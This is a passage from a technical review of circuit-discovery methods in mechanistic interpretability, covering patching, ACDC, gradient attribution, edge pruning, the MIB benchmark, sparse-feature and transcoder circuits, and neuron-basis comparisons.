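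A more serious problem is that the controls may come from different layers than the chosen groups. Xu states that the controls in the two synthetic tests came from the same layers, but does not say this for the natural-text tests, and the general procedure draws controls from anywhere in the model. If the natural-text tests followed that procedure, a random group of ten OLMo heads would contain, on average, fewer than one from the first two layers, where all ten chosen heads are. Removing early heads might do more damage because every later layer depends on them. Xu requires same-layer controls in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* for a similar reason, since different layers contribute different amounts to the output. In the synthetic tests, where the layers match, the increase in loss was only 1.8 standard deviations above the controls for OLMo and 2.1 for Pythia.

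Another weakness of those synthetic tests is that the models could barely do the task. OLMo got 20 of 2,000 answers right (1%) before the ablation and five after it. Its initial accuracy was far above the 0.01% expected from guessing among the 9,900 possible tokens, so it was copying occasionally. But its loss before ablation was 9.47, worse than the 9.20 it would have had by assigning equal probability to each of those tokens. We can learn little about a working induction circuit by making such poor performance worse. The five heads also attend mainly to the current token, whereas an induction head attends to the token after an earlier match. Removing them may have disrupted the model's processing in general, and Xu did not check whether unrelated abilities survived.

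The search relied partly on labels for known head functions, so it was not fully automatic. The labels probably mattered less in Pythia's natural-text test, where Xu lists a specific function for only one of the nine heads. The selection rule also favoured certain group sizes, based partly on the successful five-head group, though Pythia's 25-head group was outside the stated range of 4 to 12.

Setting outputs to zero might exaggerate the damage, as Xu acknowledges, though elsewhere it has made only a modest difference compared with replacing them with their averages. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five heads important for maths lowered arithmetic scores by 60.2% with zeros and 55.4% with averages. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the results of the two methods also agreed closely for most models, but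 much less so for GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. Xu's study is a single-author preprint that tested one group per model and kind of input, so the contrast between the two ordinary models and the mixture of experts may not hold more widely.

### When co-activation is worth using

OLMo's 256 heads can form more than 10¹⁷ groups of ten. If clustering narrows these to ten candidates, testing each along with 19 controls takes only 200 ablations. Hod and colleagues' results suggest that such a shortlist will contain more important groups than a random one, though many of its groups will be ordinary. It makes most sense to cluster on inputs of one kind and to test on a task the model performs well.

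A removal test can give a much clearer result, as Wang (2026) shows in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. Wang grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by their weights and tested a group of 30 that included all five of the model's known induction heads. The test measured how much lower the model's loss was on the second appearance of a block of 128 random tokens than on the first. Freezing the 30 heads at their average output removed 94.7% of this improvement. Freezing a random group with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9% across five such groups. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so testing whole groups can reveal contributions that a search for individual heads would miss.

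Wang used weights to find the groups, so their success doesn't validate co-activation. But Wang also found that pairs of neurons with closely matching output and input weights had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Strongly connected neurons tend to be active together, so co-activation has a reasonable chance of finding them, even though many other pairs correlate for other reasons.

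Once a group passes the removal test, removing parts of it can show how much the group depends on each member. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that influence the same predictions, rather than neurons that are active together. They measured damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions are unchanged and grows as they change more. One group of six neurons promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". With most of the other neurons in the same layers already switched off, removing all six gave a divergence of 4.56, but removing any one of them left it at 0.06 to 0.07, about where it was with all six present, so the six are largely substitutes for one another. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text,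 removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

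## How do interventions and gradients find the part of a network behind one behaviour?

Ablation can find the parts of a network behind a behaviour, as well as check groups that a researcher has already found. The researcher ablates each part in turn, records how the behaviour changes, and uses the results to decide which parts to keep, without clustering anything first. This takes many runs, so many newer methods use gradients to estimate each ablation's effect.

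### Choosing a behaviour and a contrast

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A researcher picks a behaviour, collects inputs that elicit it, and chooses a numerical measure of how strongly the network shows it. The researcher also decides what counts as a node, which may be an attention head, a whole MLP layer, a neuron or a learned feature, and then searches for the important nodes and edges.

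A standard example is indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They gave the model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They measured the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

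Each "clean" sentence also needs a "corrupted" partner that should differ only in the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced Mary, John and John with three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes only the second "John" to a third name, which makes "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. Ablating a node then means replacing its activation on the clean sentence with its activation on the corrupted one.

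The choice of corrupted sentence matters because the search can detect only the parts of the network that respond differently to the two sentences. A head that recognises that some name must come next does the same thing on both, so replacing its activation changes nothing. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the corrupted sentence therefore helps to define the task. If it contains a random name, for instance, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random one.

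### Patching a node and patching a path

Activation patching tests one node at a time. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean sentence with one node's activation replaced by the stored value. Later layers recompute as usual, and the researcher records how far the logit difference moves from its value on the unmodified clean sentence. For one pair of sentences, testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 forward passes, including an unmodified run on each sentence.

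The result includes every effect of the node, direct or through later nodes, so it doesn't identify the edges. Path patching isolates the direct influence of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues did this in four forward passes:

1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean sentence and store the activations.
3. Run it on the clean sentence again, giving the sender its corrupted output and freezing every other head at its clean output. Record the input that reaches the receiver.
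4. Run it on the clean sentence once more, giving the receiver the recorded input and letting everything after it recompute. Measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in the third pass stops influence from travelling through them. The MLP layers still recompute their outputs, so a path through an MLP counts as direct. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general way of stating and testing claims about where a behaviour is located.

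Wang and colleagues started from the output and worked backwards. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, so Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. Patching two other late heads raised the difference, so these heads normally work against the correct answer.

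They then took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect them. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so these heads normally reduce that attention. They get their information from heads that respond to the repetition of "John". Two of those attend from the second "John" to the first, and two are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". The induction heads depend on heads in layers 2 and 4 that attend to the previous token. GPT-2 small thus detects which name has appeared twice, reduces attention to that name and copies the other one.

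Activation patching also helped to show what information passes between these heads. The four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal both which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and the position signal matters more. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the names were random but the positions stayed the same, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the first "John" and "Mary" swapped places but "John" was still the repeated name, it fell to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name.

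The full circuit has 26 heads, and it retains 87% of the logit difference when every head outside it is set to its average output on the corrupted sentences. But ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with dropout may have caused this compensation. Testing one node at a time can miss backups that have little effect until other nodes are ablated.

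### ACDC removes one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole graph and works from the output towards the input. At each node, it temporarily removes one incoming edge by replacing the signal on that edge with its corrupted value. It then compares two KL divergences, both measured from the full model's predictions:

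KL(full model, graph without the edge) − KL(full model, current graph) < τ

If the inequality holds, the algorithm leaves the edge out. The threshold τ controls the size of the final circuit. Each test uses the current graph, so the outcome can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the edges. Conmy and colleagues saw this happen in one case.

Testing every edge by intervention takes one forward pass per edge for each pair of inputs. Every node can affect every later node through the residual stream, so GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges even when each node is a whole attention head or MLP layer.

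ACDC did well in early tests, but its results varied considerably with the settings. In one task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. All 68 edges that ACDC selected belonged to a circuit that researchers had found by hand, and ACDC recovered all five of that circuit's component types. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference on the names task, ACDC missed the heads that work against the correct answer, because removing such a head improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced ablated activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it set them to zero.

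### Estimating every edge with gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations gives an estimate of what a full replacement would do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this idea to edges and called the method edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of an edge is

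score = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂r

Here a and a′ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, r is the receiver's input, and L is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference. The gradient comes from the clean run. One backward pass gives the gradient at every receiver, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all 32,491 edges. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

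The estimate is exact only if the output changes in a straight line between the two activations. Suppose that

f(a) = ReLU(a − 1)

and that a is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. At the clean point the slope is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (0 − 2) = −2, twice the true change. At the corrupted point the slope is 0, so an estimate made there would be 0, as if the unit didn't matter at all.

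Integrated gradients avoid this error by averaging the slope along the whole route between the two points. The slope is 0 while a is below 1 and 1 while it is above 1, so the average is ½ and the estimate is ½ × (0 − 2) = −1, which is correct. Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP to make EAP-IG. Their method blends the corrupted and clean inputs in m steps and uses the average gradient:

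score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂r at step k

The sum runs from k = 1 to m, and step k uses an input that is k/m of the way from corrupted to clean. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which still leaves some error. In the ReLU example, the five values of a are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and three of them have a slope of 1, so the estimate is −1.2. Using five steps takes six forward passes and five backward passes, since the last step is the clean input itself. A variant blends internal activations layer by layer instead of the inputs, which multiplies the number of steps by the number of layers.

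Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. The KL divergence between the unmodified model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient on the clean input is zero for every edge, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

Such errors are common. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the results of exact patching (R² = 0.27) and typically overestimated the effect by a factor of about two. Yet EAP still matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A circuit depends mostly on which edges rank highest, so large errors in the scores don't necessarily make it much less accurate.

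Gradient estimates can miss important edges. Hanna and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on six tasks, including one in which the verb must agree with its subject. On that task, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored an essential edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low. EAP-IG avoided this mistake, and its circuits equalled or beat EAP's on every task. On the names task, however, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while circuits chosen by exact patching soon passed 80%.

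### Learning which edges to keep

Scoring edges separately can miss combinations that matter only together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead train all the choices at once. The model's own weights stay fixed, and each edge gets a mask m between 0 and 1 that controls what the receiver gets from the sender:

m·a + (1 − m)·a′

An edge carries its clean signal when its mask m is 1 and the corrupted signal when m is 0. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the number of edges down towards a target. Adding random noise during training and clipping mask values to between 0 and 1 makes the masks more likely to settle at exactly 0 or 1. A threshold then rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

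Each training step takes a forward and a backward pass through the masked model, plus ordinary forward passes to get the corrupted activations and the full model's predictions. The number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of edges. Memory is the larger problem, because each receiver now gets its own mixture of signals and the model has to store every earlier node's output separately.

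Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on the names task, using circuits with about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model (lower is better) and the running time on one H100 processor.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
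| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Bhaskar and colleagues calculated that choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than chance at this size. EAP was by far the fastest method on 200 examples. On 100,000, Edge Pruning was faster than EAP because they kept its number of training steps fixed.

They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times larger, on true-or-false logic problems. When the prompt contained only instructions, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges got 79.25% of the answers right, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt also contained worked examples, a circuit with 1,464 edges got 87.25% right, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, so the model probably uses much of the same mechanism for both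 kinds of prompt. This was a large model for circuit discovery in 2024, and the experiment used 32 H100 processors.

### How the methods compare on a common benchmark

These early studies used different tasks, output measures and circuit sizes, which made their results hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods under the same conditions. It covers the names task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

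For a circuit C, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the clean and corrupted answers, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every edge corrupted. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network. Each method must supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The benchmark then plots f against the proportion of edges and computes two areas.

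The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve. Higher is better, and the ratio can exceed 1 because a circuit may outperform the network if it leaves out parts that work against the correct answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, so CMD penalises a circuit for doing either better or worse than the network. This makes CMD more suitable for explaining what the network does.

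The table gives CMD scores from Mueller and colleagues and from a competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder ARC questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
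| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Average of four methods (2025) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Stable edges only (2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average, counting both CMD and CPR. The learned mask in the table comes from uniform gradient sampling, not Edge Pruning. Node scores do badly because keeping a node means keeping all its outgoing edges, which makes the circuits large.

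Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the gradient methods are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that it tests each edge separately, which can be misleading when edges interact. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), where a and b are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing either alone leaves the output at 1, so exact patching gives each a score of 0, even though replacing both reduces the output to 0. If a and b move together from corrupted to clean, the slope with respect to each is 1 for half of the path, so integrated gradients give each a score of −½. ACDC would remove one and keep the other, so its circuit would work but omit the backup.

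The competition entries improved on the baselines mainly by making the scores more stable. The four-method average in the table, by Mondorf and colleagues, combines EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. It reached a CPR of 2.43 on the names task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that some edges help on some examples and hurt on others, so they resampled the data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This gave excellent CMD scores on the names task but did much worse than plain EAP on multiple choice in Llama (0.45 compared with 0.09). A third team scored whole paths from input to output, which worked well in GPT-2 small (0.02) but badly in Qwen (0.57).

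Small differences between CMD scores are weak evidence about how well small circuits perform, because half of the score comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges. Circuits that recover nothing until they include every edge would score about 0.75, as random circuits do in GPT-2 small. A method would score about 0.03, the same as EAP, if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything with 5% or more. EAP's good score is therefore compatible with its failure in the test by Bhaskar and colleagues, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

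The scores also depend on how the evaluation ablates edges. EAP's CMD on the names task in GPT-2 small rises from 0.03 to 0.29 if it chooses edges using average activations instead of corrupted ones. Mueller and colleagues expected a gap of this kind, because the benchmark tests circuits with corrupted activations. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, changing the type of ablation can even reverse the ranking of methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and Ye, 2026) reports cases in which this kind of test gives the better score to the worse of two circuits of equal size.

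### What a chosen task adds and what it leaves out

The absolute-value network shows the advantage of these methods over co-activation. With x = 3 as the clean input and x = −3 as the corrupted one, the output is 3 for both. Replacing ReLU(x) with its corrupted value of 0 changes the output to 0, and replacing ReLU(−x) with its corrupted value of 3 changes it to 6. Replacing the disconnected copy of ReLU(x) changes nothing. Patching therefore finds both halves of the circuit, which are never active together, and excludes the copy, whose correlation with ReLU(x) is 1. It also identifies the direction and sign of each effect.

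But the result depends on the examples. If every input is positive, ReLU(−x) is always 0 and the search leaves it out. Averaging the signed effects can also hide both neurons. With x = −3 as the clean input and 3 as the corrupted one, replacing ReLU(x) raises the output by 3 instead of lowering it by 3, and replacing ReLU(−x) lowers it by 3 instead of raising it. If the examples include equal numbers of this pair and its reverse, each neuron's average effect is zero, so neither looks more important than the disconnected copy.

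*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by grouping examples that the model seems to process in similar ways, then finding a circuit for each group. It shows that without this grouping, existing methods can merge different mechanisms into one circuit, even when that circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well.

Unlike co-activation, patching also requires researchers to first choose a behaviour, an output measure and well-matched pairs of inputs. *CircuitKIT* identifies building these pairs as the main practical obstacle to studying new tasks, and tries to reduce the work with templates that turn ordinary datasets into pairs. Some inputs, such as a request to write a poem, have no obvious corrupted partner, and patching will miss behaviours that nobody has thought to study.

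A circuit found for one task may not work on other tasks either. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to name a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. On the task of naming a capital's country, this circuit recovered 61% as much of the model's performance as that task's own circuit did. The country circuit recovered only 20% as much on the category task as the category circuit did, although the nodes the two circuits share are the same in both tests. Each new behaviour therefore usually requires a new search. To avoid this, *MechRL* (2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to remove edges from the graph. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent also found circuits for behaviours outside its training set, without a separate search for each.

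A detailed circuit can still help predict what a model will do on new inputs. Because GPT-2 small finds the answer to the names task by detecting which name appears twice, Wang and colleagues expected it to make mistakes when both names appeared twice. They inserted a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the mention of the two names and the sentence in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Repeating "John" instead caused almost no errors, so the extra sentence alone did not explain the increase.

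Wang and colleagues could make this prediction because they had worked out what the heads do by studying attention patterns and running further experiments. Automated methods mostly leave that work to the researcher, which *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls their major downside. Edge Pruning removed more than 99.9% of CodeLlama's edges, but Bhaskar and colleagues still examined only a small region of the remaining circuit by hand. What they found led them to a conjecture about its role but did not explain how the model solves the problems.

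## Should the parts of a circuit be neurons or learned features?

A search algorithm can identify which nodes matter to a behaviour, but someone still has to work out what each node does. That is hard when the node is a polysemantic neuron, and harder when it is a whole attention head or MLP layer with many unrelated functions. Many researchers have therefore trained a second network to learn features that are easier to interpret, and used those as nodes instead of the network's own units. These learned features have produced some of the most readable circuits so far, but they reproduce the original network imperfectly, and recent experiments suggest that neurons were a better choice than most researchers assumed.

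### Circuits made of sparse features

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x of activations, such as the output of an MLP layer, and rewrites it as

x = f₁v₁ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, fᵢ is that feature's activation on the current input, b is a constant vector, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The autoencoder computes the activations from x, typically with a weight matrix followed by a ReLU. Training minimises

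‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ)

The penalty keeps most features at zero, but it also causes errors. Suppose only one feature is present, with true strength s. Training then chooses the estimate f that minimises (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 comes out as 0.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 features for every dimension. The autoencoders' reconstruction error, ε, accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They kept each error as a separate node, so the features and errors together reproduce the model exactly. They estimated the effect of every node with integrated gradients, kept the nodes whose effect was above a threshold, and did the same for edges.

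The test was subject-verb agreement, using sentence openings that ranged from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". The two inputs in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. When everything outside the circuit was set to its average activation, fewer than 100 feature nodes recovered most of the model's preference for the correct verb, while about 1,500 neurons recovered only half of it. The comparison is uneven because each error node is a whole vector rather than a single number. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those in the attention and MLP layers did less harm.

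One circuit, for sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb, was small enough to read. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the clause's boundary and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. This is a plausible account of the grammar, but the 86-node circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Most of the performance therefore depends on nodes that Marks and colleagues left out to keep the circuit readable.

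Readable features can also help people change a model. Marks and colleagues built a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using training data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time. A person then read the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, or 93.1% with further training, and the classifier's output then predicted gender poorly. Removing neurons instead of features gave an accuracy of 75.5%.

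### Transcoders take the place of MLP neurons

An autoencoder describes activations at one point in a network, so it doesn't explain how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder reads the layer's input and predicts the output from a few active features, which can then stand in for the layer's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, used a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. At layer 3, for example,

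a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the stream, a₃ holds the activations of the layer's features, and ŷ₃ is the predicted MLP output. The E and D matrices hold the features' incoming and outgoing weights. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the following, summed over layers:

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here y is the true MLP output, dᵢ contains all of feature i's outgoing weights, and λ and c are constants. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and enlarging its outgoing weights to match. Because tanh levels off at 1, increasing the activation of an already strongly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty is close to a count of active features.

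Sharing features across layers shortens the circuits. When a model completes the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer give a path of seven Copenhagen features that activate one another in turn. The cross-layer transcoder represents them all with features in the first layer. But the separate transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer transcoder hides. If the original model also strengthens them this way, the shorter circuit is less accurate.

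### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues replace a model's MLP neurons with transcoder features and call the result a replacement model. Their best one for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% probability. Still, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's particular answers.

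They therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalisation scaling factors and MLP outputs. In the replacement, they hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at the recorded values, and add to each predicted MLP output the difference needed to match the recorded one. These corrections remove every error, so the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt.

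An attribution graph describes this corrected model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the scores of likely next tokens. The strength of an edge is

(activation of the source) × (weight from source to target)

This weight sums all the routes from the source's outgoing weights to the target's incoming weights, through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. Every step between features is now linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives input from a feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a feature with activation 3 and weight −0.2, and an error node that supplies 0.3. Its input is 2 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7, so it is active. A researcher can trace the 2 and the −0.6 further back, but not the 0.3, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

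Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

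### What the graphs revealed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both a two-step route and a shortcut.

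Lindsey and colleagues checked this by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

They also prompted the model to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the probability of the final word, while changing them at other tokens had no effect. The model had apparently selected a rhyme in advance, though such features appeared in only about half of the poems they studied.

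For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 to itself in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

These interventions are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. The researchers usually set features to the negative of their normal values instead of to zero, and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the greatest effect. The examples were also chosen from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

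### What the replacement leaves out

The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features per token. The largest for the 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence from input to output ran entirely through features, and error nodes accounted for the rest. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% ran entirely through features. Errors can dominate on unusual text. When Haiku refused a disguised request for malware, for example, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request.

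A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the replacement works like the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Influence in the graph was still a useful guide to how much ablating one feature would change another, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

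Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attends to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows this only as an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of features and add the explanation to the graph.

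Graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature can matter by being off, as ReLU(−x) did in the absolute-value network. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people normally suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues use these suppressed features to explain why the model sometimes invents facts, and they had to compare prompts about known and unknown names to find the features.

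Each graph describes only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to find connections that hold for all prompts by computing the fixed weight V between every pair of features, but many large weights linked features that are never active together. Co-activation turned out to be useful here as a filter. For a source with activation a and a target with activation b, they multiplied the weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

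V · E[ab] / E[b]

This made the strongest connections much easier to interpret. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, E[ab] is zero, so the connection disappears from the list, however strong it is.

The choice of features can also misrepresent the computation. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note in a joint report that other work suggests language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Transcoders instead produce a collection of features for particular combinations of digits. Larger transcoders also tend to split concepts into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

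### A fairer test for neurons

Marks and colleagues called any single coordinate of a layer's activations a "neuron", whether or not it came directly from an activation function. For MLPs, they compared features with coordinates of the layer's output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this was the wrong comparison. In a gated MLP layer, the final weight matrix, called the down-projection, mixes the neurons' activations into the layer's output. A single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B can write to all 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit may need thousands of them as nodes to preserve that neuron's effect. Arora and colleagues found that using the activations before the down-projection made circuits about 100 times smaller.

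That brought neurons close to autoencoder features, and a better way of estimating their effects closed the remaining gap. Integrated gradients can be noisy in deep models, so Arora and colleagues replaced them with RelP, which treats the attention patterns, the scaling factors in normalisation, and part of the activation function as constants when it computes the gradient. Llama's activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, and RelP holds that number fixed.

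RelP also halves the gradient wherever a gated layer multiplies two signals. If both signals equal x, for example, the neuron outputs x², which has a slope of 2x. Multiplying that slope by the input gives 2x², twice the true output. Halving the slope corrects this, and the scores then add up to the right total without averaging over several steps. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten in the comparison. RelP changes only how the researcher ranks the nodes, and the final tests run on the original model.

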